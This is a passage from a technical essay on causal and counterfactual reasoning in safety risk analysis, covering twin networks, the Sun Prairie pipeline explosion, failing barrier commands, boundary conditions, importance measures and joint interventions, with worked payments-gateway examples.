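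Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues adapted twin networks to accident analysis. The analyst takes an existing risk model and makes a second copy of each variable that the imagined change could affect. The two worlds share all the other variables. In their introductory example, a fire has damaged a building whose sprinklers failed. The sprinklers and the damage each get a copy, and everything else, including the alarm, is shared. The copied sprinkler variable loses its incoming arrows and is set to "worked". Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of twin networks was developed for models in which every variable is an exact function of its causes, and they cite work on health risks as a precedent for using Bayesian networks instead.

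### Why the tables do not settle it

If the investigator runs the three steps on the same incident but changes nothing, the operators do not roll back in the imagined case, just as they did not in reality. The loss should be certain, because it happened. But the calculation gives it a probability of 0.39 × 0.60 + 0.61 × 0.10, or about 0.30.

This is because the severity of the fault was not the only thing that decided the outcome. A severe fault without a rollback leads to a loss 60% of the time, and the model leaves out whatever made the difference in this incident. The first step therefore cannot update that factor, and the third step in effect draws the outcome at random again.

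Galhotra and Halpern (2024) discuss this error in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*. They attribute it to a passage in Pearl's textbook and credit the philosopher Sander Beckers with finding it. In their example, a variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone observes a 1, yet the three steps still give a probability of one half that it is 1. Galhotra and Halpern report that Beckers also showed that there is no obvious way to repair the procedure.

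The three steps are correct for functional models. In such a model, each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and a background term for everything else, so all the chance is in the background terms. Once the evidence has updated these terms, the bad luck of the real incident carries over to the imagined one. A probability table lacks these terms, and Balke and Pearl observe that several functional models can correspond to the same Bayesian network and give different answers to the same counterfactual question.

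A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the probability of loss is 0.6 if a barrier fails and 0.2 if it works, and the barrier fails for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects losses. In one incident, the barrier failed and transactions were lost. How likely is it that a working barrier would have prevented the loss?

Each incident belongs to one of four types, depending on whether it would end in loss with a working barrier and whether it would without one. Among 100 incidents, the two types that end in loss when the barrier fails must add up to 60, and the two that end in loss when it works must add up to 20. Several ways of dividing the incidents among the four types satisfy both conditions.

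| Type of incident, per 100 | Most losses in common | Independent | No losses in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost whether or not the barrier works | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Lost only if the barrier fails | 40 | 48 | 60 |
| Lost only if the barrier works | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Safe either way | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Share of the 60 losses that a working barrier would have averted | 0.667 | 0.8 | 1 |

All three columns agree with the table of probabilities. They would also agree with the results of a perfect experiment, because each incident happens only once, with the barrier either working or not, and nobody can observe its type. The probability that a working barrier would have averted the loss is therefore between 0.667 and 1, and more data of the same kind will not narrow the range. Balke and Pearl developed a general procedure for finding such bounds and applied it to product liability cases and to medical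 trials in which patients do not take the assigned treatment.

Galhotra and Halpern get a single number by assuming that the outcomes under different settings of a variable's causes are independent. This means that once the other direct causes are known, how an incident turns out with a failed barrier doesn't help predict how it would turn out with a working one. In the example, 60% of incidents would be lost with a failed barrier, and 80% of those would be safe with a working one, which gives 0.8. The main attraction of their result is that an analyst can calculate this number from ordinary records, without experiments.

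Any Bayesian network requires part of their assumption. Halpern and a co-author showed that the mechanisms of different variables must be independent for the network to have the independences its graph implies. But that result does not cover independence across different settings of the same variable's causes, which the 0.8 depends on. Galhotra and Halpern consider this extra assumption reasonable if the model includes every direct cause of the outcome and all of them are observable. The assumption fails if a hidden factor influences the outcome both with and without the barrier.

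In a payment system, the hidden factor could be the stability of the bank's settlement partner. Suppose that the partner is unstable in half of the incidents. With an unstable partner, the probability of loss is 0.9 if the barrier fails and 0.4 if it works. With a stable partner, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.2, so the barrier's table has not changed. But 75% of the losses with a failed barrier occurred when the partner was unstable, so applying the independence assumption within each group gives 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.70. Adding one relevant variable has changed the answer from 0.80 to 0.70. An analyst who uses the independence assumption is therefore also assuming that no such variable is missing.

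Knowing how the barrier works can give a better answer than a general assumption. If a working barrier never causes a loss, there are no incidents of the type "lost only if the barrier works", and the answer is exactly 0.667. That condition is plausible for a queue limit set well above normal traffic, but less so for a rollback, which could itself interrupt payments in progress. The independence assumption implies that the working barrier causes the loss in 8 of every 100 incidents, and an engineer who knows the system may be able to say whether that is credible.

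To compare future actions, it is enough to know that the probability of loss is 0.6 with a failed barrier and 0.2 with a working one. The uncertainty about types matters only when someone asks what the barrier would have done in an incident whose outcome is already known.

### The Sun Prairie explosion

The most detailed application of twin networks to safety in this literature concerns the 2018 accident in Sun Prairie, where a drilling contractor without its own notification struck a gas main. The explosion killed one person, injured eight others, and caused about 20 million dollars of damage. US pipeline regulators identified the missing notification as the root cause. But in the hearings, the contractor argued that the old markings it relied on were wrong, and the company that had made them replied that careful digging would have avoided the pipe anyway. Nobody could verify or refute the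 claim about the markings.

Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues applied these arguments to a risk model with 23 variables and 36 arrows, reduced from a model with 64 variables. They entered what investigators knew about the site: a professional excavator, a distribution pipeline beneath pavement, and a drill path next to the pipe and deeper than its cover. With these conditions and no notification, the model produced the 25.75% given in the previous section. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues then updated the background using the fact that the drill hit the pipe, and calculated four alternatives.

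| Scenario | What changes in the imagined world | Probability of hitting the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| A | The contractor gives notice | 10.39% |
| B | The markings are wrong | 68.03% |
| C | The markings are wrong, but the contractor gives notice | 11.85% |
| D | The markings are wrong, but the contractor checks them with a test hole and keeps its distance from the pipe | 60.75% |

Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly small changes in each variable affect the result, to choose the precautions in scenario D. By this measure, the two most influential errors in scenario B were digging before checking the markings and failing to keep clear of the pipe. Avoiding both lowers the probability by only about 7 percentage points. They conclude that if a contractor works from someone else's wrong markings, only a notification makes a large difference, and that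 the industry needs further barriers for when nobody gives notice.

The four scenarios use the same evidence, so comparing them with one another is fair. Comparing them with the 25.75% baseline is less sound, because the baseline, unlike the scenarios, doesn't take the hit into account, and it would be higher if it did. Suppose that half of all sites matching the description have a 45% chance of a hit and the other half have a 5% chance, for an average of 25%. After a hit, the probability that the site was one of the dangerous ones is 90%, so the chance of a hit in an imagined second dig with nothing changed is 41%. The same calculation on any such mixture gives a result at least as high as the average. In a functional model, the baseline would be 100%, since the hit happened.

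The reduction in scenario A would be larger if it were measured from a baseline with the same evidence, so the published comparison probably understates the benefit of a notification in this accident. For the same reason, it exaggerates the harm done by wrong markings, which Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues say make a hit 2.25 times as likely as the prior figure, although their own numbers give a ratio of 2.64. They criticise earlier studies of gas incidents in Japan, storm damage to power lines and the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity network for presenting the general effect of an intervention as a counterfactual, without using the evidence of what actually happened. Their own 25.75% figure also leaves out such evidence.

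The scenarios also have the weakness of probability tables. The imagined copy of "pipeline hit" has the same table as the real one, and the two share only their background causes. This is another form of Galhotra and Halpern's independence assumption, and the study does not state it or test how much the results depend on it.

Scenario C is itself somewhat suspect. A notification should help mainly because the locating service then marks the pipes correctly, yet in the model a notification has nearly the same benefit when the markings are wrong. This may reflect something real, such as other precautions that follow a notification. But the finding that only a notification helps depends on this feature of the model, which the evidence from one accident cannot confirm.

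### The objection that counterfactuals oversimplify accidents

Accident investigators used counterfactuals long before anyone attached probabilities to them. A typical finding has the form "but for this failure, the accident would not have happened". Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues cite two US reports that reason this way. One traces the crash of Asiana flight 214 to a lack of pilot training, and the other traces the crash of US Air flight 1016 to the crew's misjudgement of the weather.

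Several safety researchers distrust this kind of reasoning. As Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues summarise the objections, Dekker and Karanikas argue that it tempts investigators to turn a complicated event into a straight chain of causes and effects, and Hollnagel and Karanikas argue that it turns the evidence into proof that somebody broke a rule, after which investigators stop looking for the reasons behind the behaviour. Some of these critics think it does more harm than good. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues themselves object that a "but for" statement gives no way to compare one imagined change with another.

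They accept all of these objections, but argue that the mistake is to look for a single necessary cause. They say that a past accident is only one way events could have unfolded, and that the investigator should ask how the probabilities would have differed under several alternatives. A network with many causes does not have to represent events as a single sequence. It can also show that a popular remedy, such as the digging precautions in scenario D, would have achieved little, whereas the official investigations of Sun Prairie went no further than the missing notification.

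This is a good answer to the charge of linearity, and to the complaint about comparison as long as the alternatives use the same evidence. It is a weaker answer to the charge that investigators stop too early, because the sensitivity analysis can only search among the variables already in the model. The Sun Prairie model sets "notification made" to "no" and omits the cable company's last-minute change of contractor, which explains why the new driller was using old markings. A notification variable does little to explain why a professional who knew the rule did not follow it.

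Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues concede much of this. They say that new technologies and conflicting evidence may require extra variables in the imagined world, for example when a pipeline carries a hydrogen blend, which can make steel brittle. They also admit that nobody can verify a counterfactual about a past event, and they advise investigators not to base recommendations on the calculated values alone.

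## What the action is and what stays the same around it

Operators can start a rollback script, switch on a traffic limit or ask the network team to cut off a region, but they cannot control whether the barrier then works. The published gateway ranking compares three barriers that have already worked, which is not the choice an operator faces. The comparison also requires everything else to be the same in the three cases.

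### A command can fail

In Hermann and Lampesberger's approach, rollback can have preconditions, such as an available pipeline, but do(rollback = works) removes their influence. The calculation then gives rollback its full benefit even if a broken pipeline makes it impossible. Setting rollback to "works" also discards the model's information about how likely rollback is to succeed. For the sample expert question about rollback after a faulty change at peak load, the four illustrative answers give an average probability of 0.805.

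The remedy is a separate variable for the command. An arrow runs from "rollback commanded" to "rollback works", alongside the arrows from the preconditions. The operator's decision becomes do(command = yes), and the table for "rollback works" stays in the model. If p is the probability that a commanded barrier works, then

P(loss | do(command)) = p × P(loss | barrier works) + (1 − p) × P(loss | attempt fails).

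For the escalated gateway situation, suppose rollback succeeds with probability 0.9, shedding with probability 0.8 and isolation with probability 0.5, and a failed attempt leaves the probability of loss at 0.27. The success probabilities are invented.

| Action | Loss if the barrier works | Probability that it works | Loss if operators command it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rollback | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.189 |
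| Traffic shedding | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.150 |
| Regional isolation | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.180 |

Shedding now ranks first. Isolation is still the best barrier when it works, but it would have to work more than two-thirds of the time to overtake shedding. Rollback could not overtake shedding even if it always worked, because its 0.18 would still be higher than shedding's 0.150.

The formula relies on two simplifying assumptions, and the ranking of the interventions can change if either is wrong. One is that a failed attempt does no harm. A half-finished isolation might interrupt payments in progress, and if that raised the probability of loss to 0.40, commanding isolation would give an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.245, the highest of the three options.

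The other assumption is that the preconditions affect losses only through the barrier. Suppose isolation works exactly when the other region has spare capacity, which is true in half of the incidents, and that those incidents are also milder. Without isolation, the probability of loss is 0.14 in the mild half and 0.40 in the severe half. With working isolation, it would be 0.02 and 0.16. The averages are still 0.27 and 0.09, but a command to isolate succeeds only in the mild half, so the probability of loss under the command is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.21, not the 0.180 calculated from the averages. The modeller therefore has to keep spare capacity in the graph, with arrows to both isolation and the loss.

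The further upstream an action is, the more its effect depends on chance. In *Structural causal modeling and STPA*, Riccardi, Compare and colleagues (2025) explain their method with a small plant in which an operator completes an emergency procedure, the procedure activates a safety device, and the device starts two cooling systems. Their probability tables imply a 23.4% chance of overheating. Setting the first cooling system to "works" reduces this to 18.9%, and setting the device to "activated" reduces it to 17.6%. Ensuring that the operator completes the procedure reduces it only to 22.4%, but this is the only one of the three actions that a manager could order.

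do(works) can still be useful. An engineer deciding where to spend next year's budget may want to know what a perfectly reliable isolation would be worth, and the gap between 0.180 and 0.09 is a reasonable answer.

Nuclear risk analysts already model repairs with something much like a command node. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for analysts who assess how close past events at power plants came to damaging a reactor core. In one example, a pump failed to start. The analyst keeps that failure as a fact and adds two events, "operators fail to repair the pump" (probability 0.1) and "the repaired pump fails to restart" (the ordinary probability of 0.002). The chance of getting the pump back is therefore 0.9 × 0.998, or about 0.90, whereas setting the pump to "works" would make it 1.

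### Boundary conditions

Two candidates are comparable only if they face the same boundary conditions: the load, operating mode, time left, other barriers and staff response. The length of the queue afterwards is not a boundary condition, because shedding should change it.

Load is the most obvious condition to keep the same. Suppose a bank runs two regions that can each process 1,000 payments per second. If 800 payments arrive per second in total, operators can isolate one region and the other can handle all the traffic, but at 1,500 it can't. If the bank measured isolation in a drill at a quiet hour and load shedding in a real incident at peak, isolation would look better partly because traffic was lighter.

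The operating mode is the configuration in which the system is running. During maintenance, only one region may be live, so isolating it would stop the service, while rollback would work as usual. A ranking of isolation and rollback for two live regions does not apply in that case.

Time affects the comparison in two ways. First, an action has to take effect before harm becomes unavoidable. If a rollback takes 20 minutes and payments will go missing in ten, the 0.18 for a working rollback doesn't apply, because the operators can't finish the rollback in time. Second, the model should count losses over the same period, called the horizon, for every action. If an analyst counts losses over ten minutes for one action and an hour for another, the shorter period will make the first look safer. The NRC avoids this by using a 24-hour horizon for all accident sequences and most components.

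The time left can also be a confounder. In Riccardi and colleagues' plant, having less time makes the operator less likely to finish the procedure, but it also shortens the safety device's exposure to abnormal conditions. Estimating the procedure's effect from records that mix long and short emergencies would therefore give a biased result.

The other barriers have to be in the same state for every candidate. If queue protection is on when the analyst evaluates shedding and off for isolation, part of the difference between the results comes from queue protection. The NRC applies this rule when it compares a plant with a deficiency to the same plant without it. If portable backup equipment could help in both cases, the analyst must include it in both. Including it only in the deficient case would make the deficiency look less serious.

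Operator response covers what people do once the action is under way. A rollback might occupy the two engineers who would otherwise reconcile missing payments by hand. Modeling them as always free to do this overstates the benefit of rolling back. NRC expects similar conflicts at power plants, so its analysts normally count the recovery of only one failed component in a system. If operators try a second recovery after a first has failed, analysts should assume less time and fewer people. They normally count a recovery only if there are clear cues that it is needed, enough time and staff, and a procedure or training for it. They must also check that tools, spare parts and supporting systems such as power are available. New information does not always change what operators do. The handbook gives the example of the Three Mile Island accident, in which a relief path stayed open for a long time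 despite new cues and the arrival of different staff.

### Writing the conditions into the barrier

A modeller can keep some of these conditions equal by making each barrier's probability of success a function of the current state. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does this for every barrier in a bow-tie, using a program that recalculates the risk of an accident while an autonomous vehicle is moving. The state consists of the faults present, the environment and the readings of monitoring software.

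The main example is a simulated car driven by a neural network that should slow down for pedestrians and other vehicles. The top event is approaching an obstacle too fast, and the last barrier before a collision is automatic emergency braking. Rain adds noise to the radar, so emergency braking is less likely to work in heavier rain, and it has no chance of working if the radar fails.

To estimate how well the neural network avoids the top event, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenes in which the only threat was a slow or stopped vehicle ahead, while weather and camera faults varied. If the top event occurred in k of the n scenes with a particular fault, they put the barrier's probability of success at

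1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there are few scenes. The estimates were then combined across the individual faults and the reading of a monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes.

Hartsell and colleagues compared the program's estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated runs, which averaged 0.829 per minute. The changing estimates fitted the collisions better than this constant rate did, even though the constant had the advantage of being calculated from the same collisions. The program overestimated the risk when its estimate exceeded one collision per minute. These results support the idea that a barrier's effectiveness should depend on the state, but they come from one simulator, and Hartsell and colleagues did not use the program to rank actions. To rank them, an operator could evaluate every candidate in the same state, so that load,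 weather and known faults were the same for each. The operator would also need to add the time left and the staff's response.

The state includes only conditions that somebody has thought of. Riccardi and colleagues checked for missing ones when they studied hydrogen-powered trains planned for Italy's Brescia–Iseo–Edolo line. They first listed what influences a hydrogen leak using STPA, a hazard analysis method for finding control actions that become unsafe in certain contexts. From that list they built a causal model of the distance within which the leaking gas can catch fire. Then they calculated how strong an unlisted confounder would have to be to substantially change an estimated effect, and asked experts whether a confounder that strong could exist.

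The experts suggested including humidity, which the hazard analysis had missed. Including it raised the estimated effect of turbulence on the distance from 1.133 to 1.205. The 90% confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that humidity matters, but the experts kept it for more detailed simulations. For the gateway, experts might similarly suggest including the state of the settlement partner or a batch job that runs every evening.

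### What an intervention leaves unchanged

Even under identical boundary conditions, the calculation relies on Pearl's premise that an action overrides one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. The rules connecting the other variables must stay the same, such as how the queue responds to load or how losses respond to a retry storm. The variables themselves may change, and shedding is meant to change the queue.

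Switching a barrier off on purpose reveals nothing about the other barriers, so an analysis can treat them as unchanged. Making the same assumption when a barrier has failed is misleading, because the cause of the failure may affect the others too.

NRC illustrates the difference with three emergency diesel generators, of which the plant needs only one. Each has a 0.0268 probability of failing while running. The handbook calculates the probability that failures with a shared cause leave the plant with no working generator.

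| Situation | Probability that shared failures leave no generator |
|---|---|
| No generator known to be out | 0.0001 |
| One out for planned maintenance | 0.00025 |
| One has failed | 0.0039 |

Two generators remain whether the third has failed or is out for planned maintenance, but the probability is about 16 times as high after a failure. A failure may be a sign of poor maintenance or a design error that also affects the other two, whereas planned maintenance is an intervention and gives no such sign. The handbook does not use causal graph notation, but its calculation distinguishes observing that a generator is out from taking it out.

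The same reasoning applies to the gateway, where rollback has already failed in the escalated situation. Suppose operators send rollback and shedding commands through the same console, which is down in 5% of incidents. A down console then accounts for half of the 10% of rollbacks that fail, so after a failed rollback the probability that the console is down is 0.5. The probability that shedding works falls from 0.80 to 0.42, and the loss probability from commanding it rises from 0.150 to 0.207. If isolation runs through separate network equipment and still works with probability 0.5, it is again the best action, with a loss probability of 0.180. But isolation has also failed once, and if that lowers its probability of working below about 0.35, shedding remains the better choice.

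A model that treats the barriers as independent cannot make this correction. Hartsell and colleagues assume that no two barriers share a failure mode and that no barrier's success depends on the outcome of the others. Rain affects both cameras and radar, but it does not violate the assumption because it is part of the state. In their car, however, the neural network and the emergency braking both act through the same component, which passes commands to the throttle, steering and brakes. A fault in that component could disable both barriers, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities would understate the risk.

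Under the NRC's rule for past events, called the failure memory approach, analysts treat whatever failed as failed but assume that whatever worked could still have failed with its usual probability. If they also kept the successes fixed, every event that ended safely would have a risk of zero, and the agency could not tell a near miss from a trivial fault. The rule also applies to tests. If the plant tests its remaining generators after a failure and they run, the analyst may not lower the 0.0039, because a shared failure is so unlikely that the tests would normally succeed anyway.

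This makes sense for judging how serious a past event was, but less sense for a live decision. An operator who has just seen the console accept a command has good evidence that it is not down, and should use that evidence. Only the first half of the rule, that failures stay failed, also applies to live decisions.

### Actions that cause harm

A barrier can work as designed and still make matters worse. The hydrogen train has valves that vent gas to keep an overheated or overfilled tank from bursting. Riccardi and colleagues' hazard analysis lists both failing to vent and venting in a tunnel, where the gas cannot disperse, as unsafe. In STPA, analysts ask whether each control action could lead to harm if it is not taken, if it is taken, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. The gateway's operators could ask the same questions about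 a rollback.

Riccardi and colleagues estimated the harm from a release with an ignition source half a metre away. In the open air, the probability of a fire or explosion was 0.05. For a release that had not caught fire in the open, they estimated a probability of 0.09 that it would have caught fire in a tunnel with the ceiling at most half a metre from the leak. They describe this as almost double.

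Only the second figure excludes releases that would have caught fire in the open, so the two figures are based on different evidence. If those releases would also catch fire in a tunnel, the probability of fire for tunnel releases in general is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.09, or about 0.14. Both figures come from a rough model built before the trains had run, using flow simulations and expert judgment. The study gives no probability for the burst that venting prevents, so it does not settle whether the valve should open in a tunnel.

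A rollback can do harm by reducing capacity. Suppose the gateway has ten servers that each handle 120 requests per second, and a rollback restarts them two at a time. Capacity falls from 1,200 to 960 requests per second during the rollback. At night, with 400 requests per second, nobody would notice. At a peak of 1,100, the queue would grow by 140 requests per second, or 42,000 over a five-minute rollback.

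The premise that other mechanisms stay unchanged still holds here, as long as the graph has an arrow from the rollback command to capacity. The arrow has to start at the command because the restarts reduce capacity whether or not the rollback succeeds. The rule linking capacity to the queue does not change. In the gateway graph that Hermann and Lampesberger describe, rollback acts only on the severity of the consequence, so a rollback at peak load would appear harmless.

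### Feedback loops

Feedback is harder to accommodate because an action can change the very load that the comparison holds fixed. If F is the number of new requests per second and clients resend a share s of all requests, the total load T settles where T = F + sT, which gives

T = F / (1 − s).

If 1,000 new requests arrive per second and 40% of all requests are resent, the gateway receives 1,667 per second. If shedding shortens the queue enough to reduce that share to 20%, the gateway receives 1,250, a quarter less. An analyst who enters 1,667 as a fixed boundary condition misses that part of the benefit.

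The benefit depends on whether clients resend refused requests, though. Suppose the gateway refuses 30% of requests, 10% of the accepted ones time out, and clients resend both kinds. Then s is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the load is 1,587, only 5% lower than before.

The boundary condition should be the number of new requests, not the total load, because the operators' actions influence only the latter. To represent the loop, the modeller still has to split the load over time. Hartsell and colleagues consider bow-ties without such interactions sufficient for many common vehicle hazards. This is plausible for a car approaching an obstacle, but in a retry storm the interaction is the hazard. Hermann and Lampesberger suggest adding the clients' retry discipline and their rules for waiting between attempts as causes of the retry storm. These variables distinguish the 25% reduction from the 5%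 one.

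## Ranking the candidate interventions

When the model allows for commands that fail, shedding traffic prevents the most losses in the escalated gateway incident. It lowers the probability of transaction loss to 0.150, from 0.27 if the operators do nothing. But shedding also turns away customers' payments, and the ranking changes when the operators count those.

### Measures of effect

The absolute reduction is the probability of loss without the action minus the probability with it. For shedding, it is 0.12, or 12 fewer losses per 100 such incidents. The risk ratio is the probability of loss with the action divided by the probability without it. For shedding, it is 0.56.

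The risk ratio and the absolute risk reduction rank the candidates in the same order when every candidate starts from the same 0.27, but they can disagree when the starting points differ. Suppose a team must choose between two incidents, and a rollback would lower the probability of loss from 0.27 to 0.189 at a busy gateway or from 0.02 to 0.005 at a quiet one. The rollback has the better risk ratio at the quiet gateway (0.25 against 0.70), but its absolute reduction there is only 0.015, compared with 0.081 at the busy one. A team that wants to prevent as many losses as possible should choose the busy gateway.

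Neither measure takes into account what an action costs. Expected cost does:

expected cost of a = cost of taking a + Σ P(end state | do(a), evidence) × cost of that end state.

In this example with invented figures, an incident with lost transactions costs the bank 100 units and the other end states cost nothing. A rollback costs 2 because engineers have to redo the release, shedding costs 6 in refused payments, and isolation costs 10 because one region has to carry all the traffic.

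| Action | Probability of loss | Absolute reduction | Risk ratio | Cost of the action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 0.189 | 0.081 | 0.70 | 2 | 20.9 |
| Traffic shedding | 0.150 | 0.120 | 0.56 | 6 | 21.0 |
| Regional isolation | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.67 | 10 | 28.0 |
| Nothing | 0.270 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27.0 |

Rollback now ranks first, although it prevents the fewest losses. Isolation removes a third of the risk but is worse than doing nothing, because it costs 10 and saves 9.

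Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose equipment. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) compare three protection systems that cost 13, 15 and 17 million euros. The expected damage is 5.31 million with the cheapest system, 0.84 million with the middle one and 0.12 million with the strongest. The middle system has the lowest total of cost and expected damage, 15.84 million. The strongest system costs 2 million more but reduces expected damage by only another 0.72 million.

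The ranking also depends on how much a loss costs. With the gateway figures, doing nothing has the lowest total cost if a loss costs less than about 25 units, rollback does between 25 and 103, and shedding does above that. A bank that puts the cost of a loss at 200 units should therefore shed traffic. Isolation never ranks first at these success rates, because shedding costs less and is more effective.

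Assigning zero damage to the other end states was a simplification that favors isolation. Hermann and Lampesberger rank their three actions by transaction loss alone, although their consequence variable also includes a partial outage. Isolating a region may prevent transaction loss by causing a partial outage. Suppose a partial outage does 20 units of damage, and its probability is 0.80 if isolation works and 0.40 if shedding works. The expected damage is then 0.09 × 100 + 0.80 × 20 = 25 for isolation and 0.12 × 100 + 0.40 × 20 = 20 for shedding, which reverses their published order.

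### A near tie

If shedding succeeds 80% of the time, rollback's expected cost is 0.1 units lower. If shedding succeeds 82% of the time, its expected cost falls to 20.7, which is lower than rollback's. The break-even point is about 80.7%, and operators of a payments gateway don't know the success rate precisely enough to tell which intervention ranks higher.

A ranking should therefore include its uncertainty. Suppose the operators know only that shedding succeeds between 70% and 90% of the time, with every value in that range equally likely. Its expected cost is then between 19.5 and 22.5, and it has a 47% chance of beating rollback, which a list with rollback first and shedding second would not show. Isolation's low rank is more secure, since its success rate would have to rise from 50% to about 89% before its expected cost fell below rollback's.

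Because the two interventions nearly tie, an operator who picks the wrong one loses at most 1.6 units within the assumed range. Arguing about the choice while the queue grows therefore makes little sense.

### Importance measures

Reliability engineers ranked safety equipment long before they had the do-notation. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the risk if a component is certain to fail, divided by the present risk. Risk reduction worth (RRW) is the present risk divided by the risk if the component never fails:

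RAW = P(harm | component fails) / P(harm)

RRW = P(harm) / P(harm | component works).

Two barriers in a system where the probability of harm is 0.24 can rank differently under RAW and RRW. The first barrier fails 10% of the time, and the probability of harm is 0.6 when it fails and 0.2 when it works, so its RAW is 2.5 and its RRW is 1.2. The second barrier fails 40% of the time, with probabilities of 0.36 and 0.16, so both its measures are 1.5. The first barrier therefore ranks higher by RAW, and the second by RRW. Vesely and colleagues recommend RRW for choosing which features to improve and RAW for deciding where maintenance matters most. By that advice, maintenance matters more for the first barrier, which already works well, and the second is the better one to improve because it has more room for improvement.

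The two measures are not independent. If q is the probability that the component fails, then

RRW = (1 − q) / (1 − q × RAW),

as Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018) show in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*. It follows that RAW can't exceed 1/q. An unreliable component never has a high RAW, because the present risk already includes its frequent failures.

Vrbanić and colleagues use this relation to compare two ways of reducing risk. A system that consists of one component with a failure probability of 0.1 has a RAW of 10. Adding a backup that itself fails half of the time halves the risk and leaves the RAW at 10. Making the original component twice as reliable also halves the risk, but doubles its RAW to 20. The two systems have the same calculated risk, but the second depends more heavily on one component staying as reliable as specified.

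Both measures use ordinary conditional probabilities. This is valid for a root event, a variable with no causes in the graph, because it has no incoming arrows for an intervention to remove. Observing it in a state and setting it to that state therefore give the same answer. Traditional fault trees assume that all their basic events are independent roots, so their users did not need do(X = x).

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show what happens when that assumption fails. They model an automated car's object detection. Two sensors each have their own detection software, and a fusion step combines the results. Occlusion and small objects impair the first sensor, while dense traffic and distance impair the second. Dense traffic also increases occlusion. The data are illustrative and do not come from a real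 car.

Gansch and colleagues calculate RRW for a missed object, once with conditioning and once with an intervention.

| Condition removed | RRW by conditioning | RRW by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Dense or average traffic | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Occlusion | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Distance | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Small or large object size | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Traffic, distance and size are root events, so conditioning and intervening give the same figure for each. Occlusion is not a root event. Scenes without it tend to have lighter traffic and larger objects, so conditioning on its absence also counts the risk reduction from those differences. An engineer who relied on conditioning would work on occlusion before distance, even though intervening on distance would remove more risk.

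In a smaller example, they calculate the effect of such a mistake. Good weather makes objects brighter and easier to detect, so bright objects are missed less often. An engineer who takes this correlation for cause and effect might add software that brightens every image, which would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Aiming for medium brightness, based on the interventional calculation, would instead lower it to 5.39%.

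Regulators use importance measures mainly to sort equipment into categories. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards questioned this practice in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman. It called the definition of importance somewhat arbitrary and noted that applications use different thresholds, whose relationship to the plant's actual risk is unknown. The committee preferred to calculate how each decision option would change the frequency of core damage, wherever analysts can do that. An operator with a causal risk model can make this kind of calculation, because the model gives the effect of each action directly.

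### Two actions at once

The committee also warned that a group of components can matter even if no single member does. The same is true of interventions, so their separate effects are not enough to determine their combined effect. To evaluate two interventions together, the modeller deletes both variables' tables and calculates P(loss | do(x₁), do(x₂)).

The table gives the perception model's probability of a missed object when the modeller sets both traffic and occlusion, relative to the probability in light traffic with nothing occluded.

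| | No occlusion | Objects largely occluded |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 3.95 |
| Dense traffic | 8.13 | 32.1 |

Adding the two separate increases would give about 11, a third of the true figure. The effects multiply because the fusion step rarely misses an object unless both sensors miss it, and each condition impairs a different sensor.

Multiplying the single effects doesn't work either. If the modeller sets only the traffic, dense traffic makes a miss 9.64 times as likely as light traffic, and 9.64 × 3.95 is 38. The 9.64 is higher than the 8.13 in the table because dense traffic also hides objects from the first sensor, an effect that is removed when the modeller fixes occlusion as well.

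Gansch and colleagues separate the two routes with path-specific interventions, which set traffic to "dense" for one route and leave it at "light" for the other. The route through the second sensor alone produces 82% of the total effect, and the route through occlusion alone produces 2%. The remaining 16% appears only when both routes are active. Closing the occlusion route would therefore remove about 18% of the effect, nine times the share it produces alone.

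Taking a second condition into account can reverse an effect. Averaged over all traffic, the system is 5.36 times as likely to miss a distant object as a close one. In light traffic the ratio is 0.76, so the system is less likely to miss distant objects than close ones.

At the gateway, working isolation lowers the probability of loss from 0.27 to 0.09, and working shedding lowers it to 0.12. If each removes the same share of the risk whether or not the other is in use, both together lower it to 0.04. If shedding prevents only losses that isolation would also prevent, the probability stays at 0.09. If the remaining region is too small to handle the traffic even after shedding, the combination could be worse than shedding alone. The model's answer depends on what the experts entered in the row of the table where both barriers work.

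Experiments on single actions, however many there are, may not be enough to rank the interventions. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) gives two models, each with two actions, a hidden condition and an outcome. In the first model the outcome requires both actions, and in the second it requires only the second action. In both, the second action normally occurs only after the first, and the first occurs only when the hidden condition is present. The models agree on all observational data and on every experiment that sets a single action. But if an experimenter blocks the first action and forces the second, the outcome never occurs in the first model and sometimes occurs in the second.

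Kekić and colleagues prove that the joint effect can be recovered if each action, along with its own hidden confounder, adds a separate amount to the outcome. Data from single interventions and ordinary records are then enough, as long as they cover the same combinations of actions. They consider this additivity assumption reasonable for many drug combinations and advertising channels. It poorly describes barriers that back each other up, because the value of a backup depends on whether the first barrier has failed.

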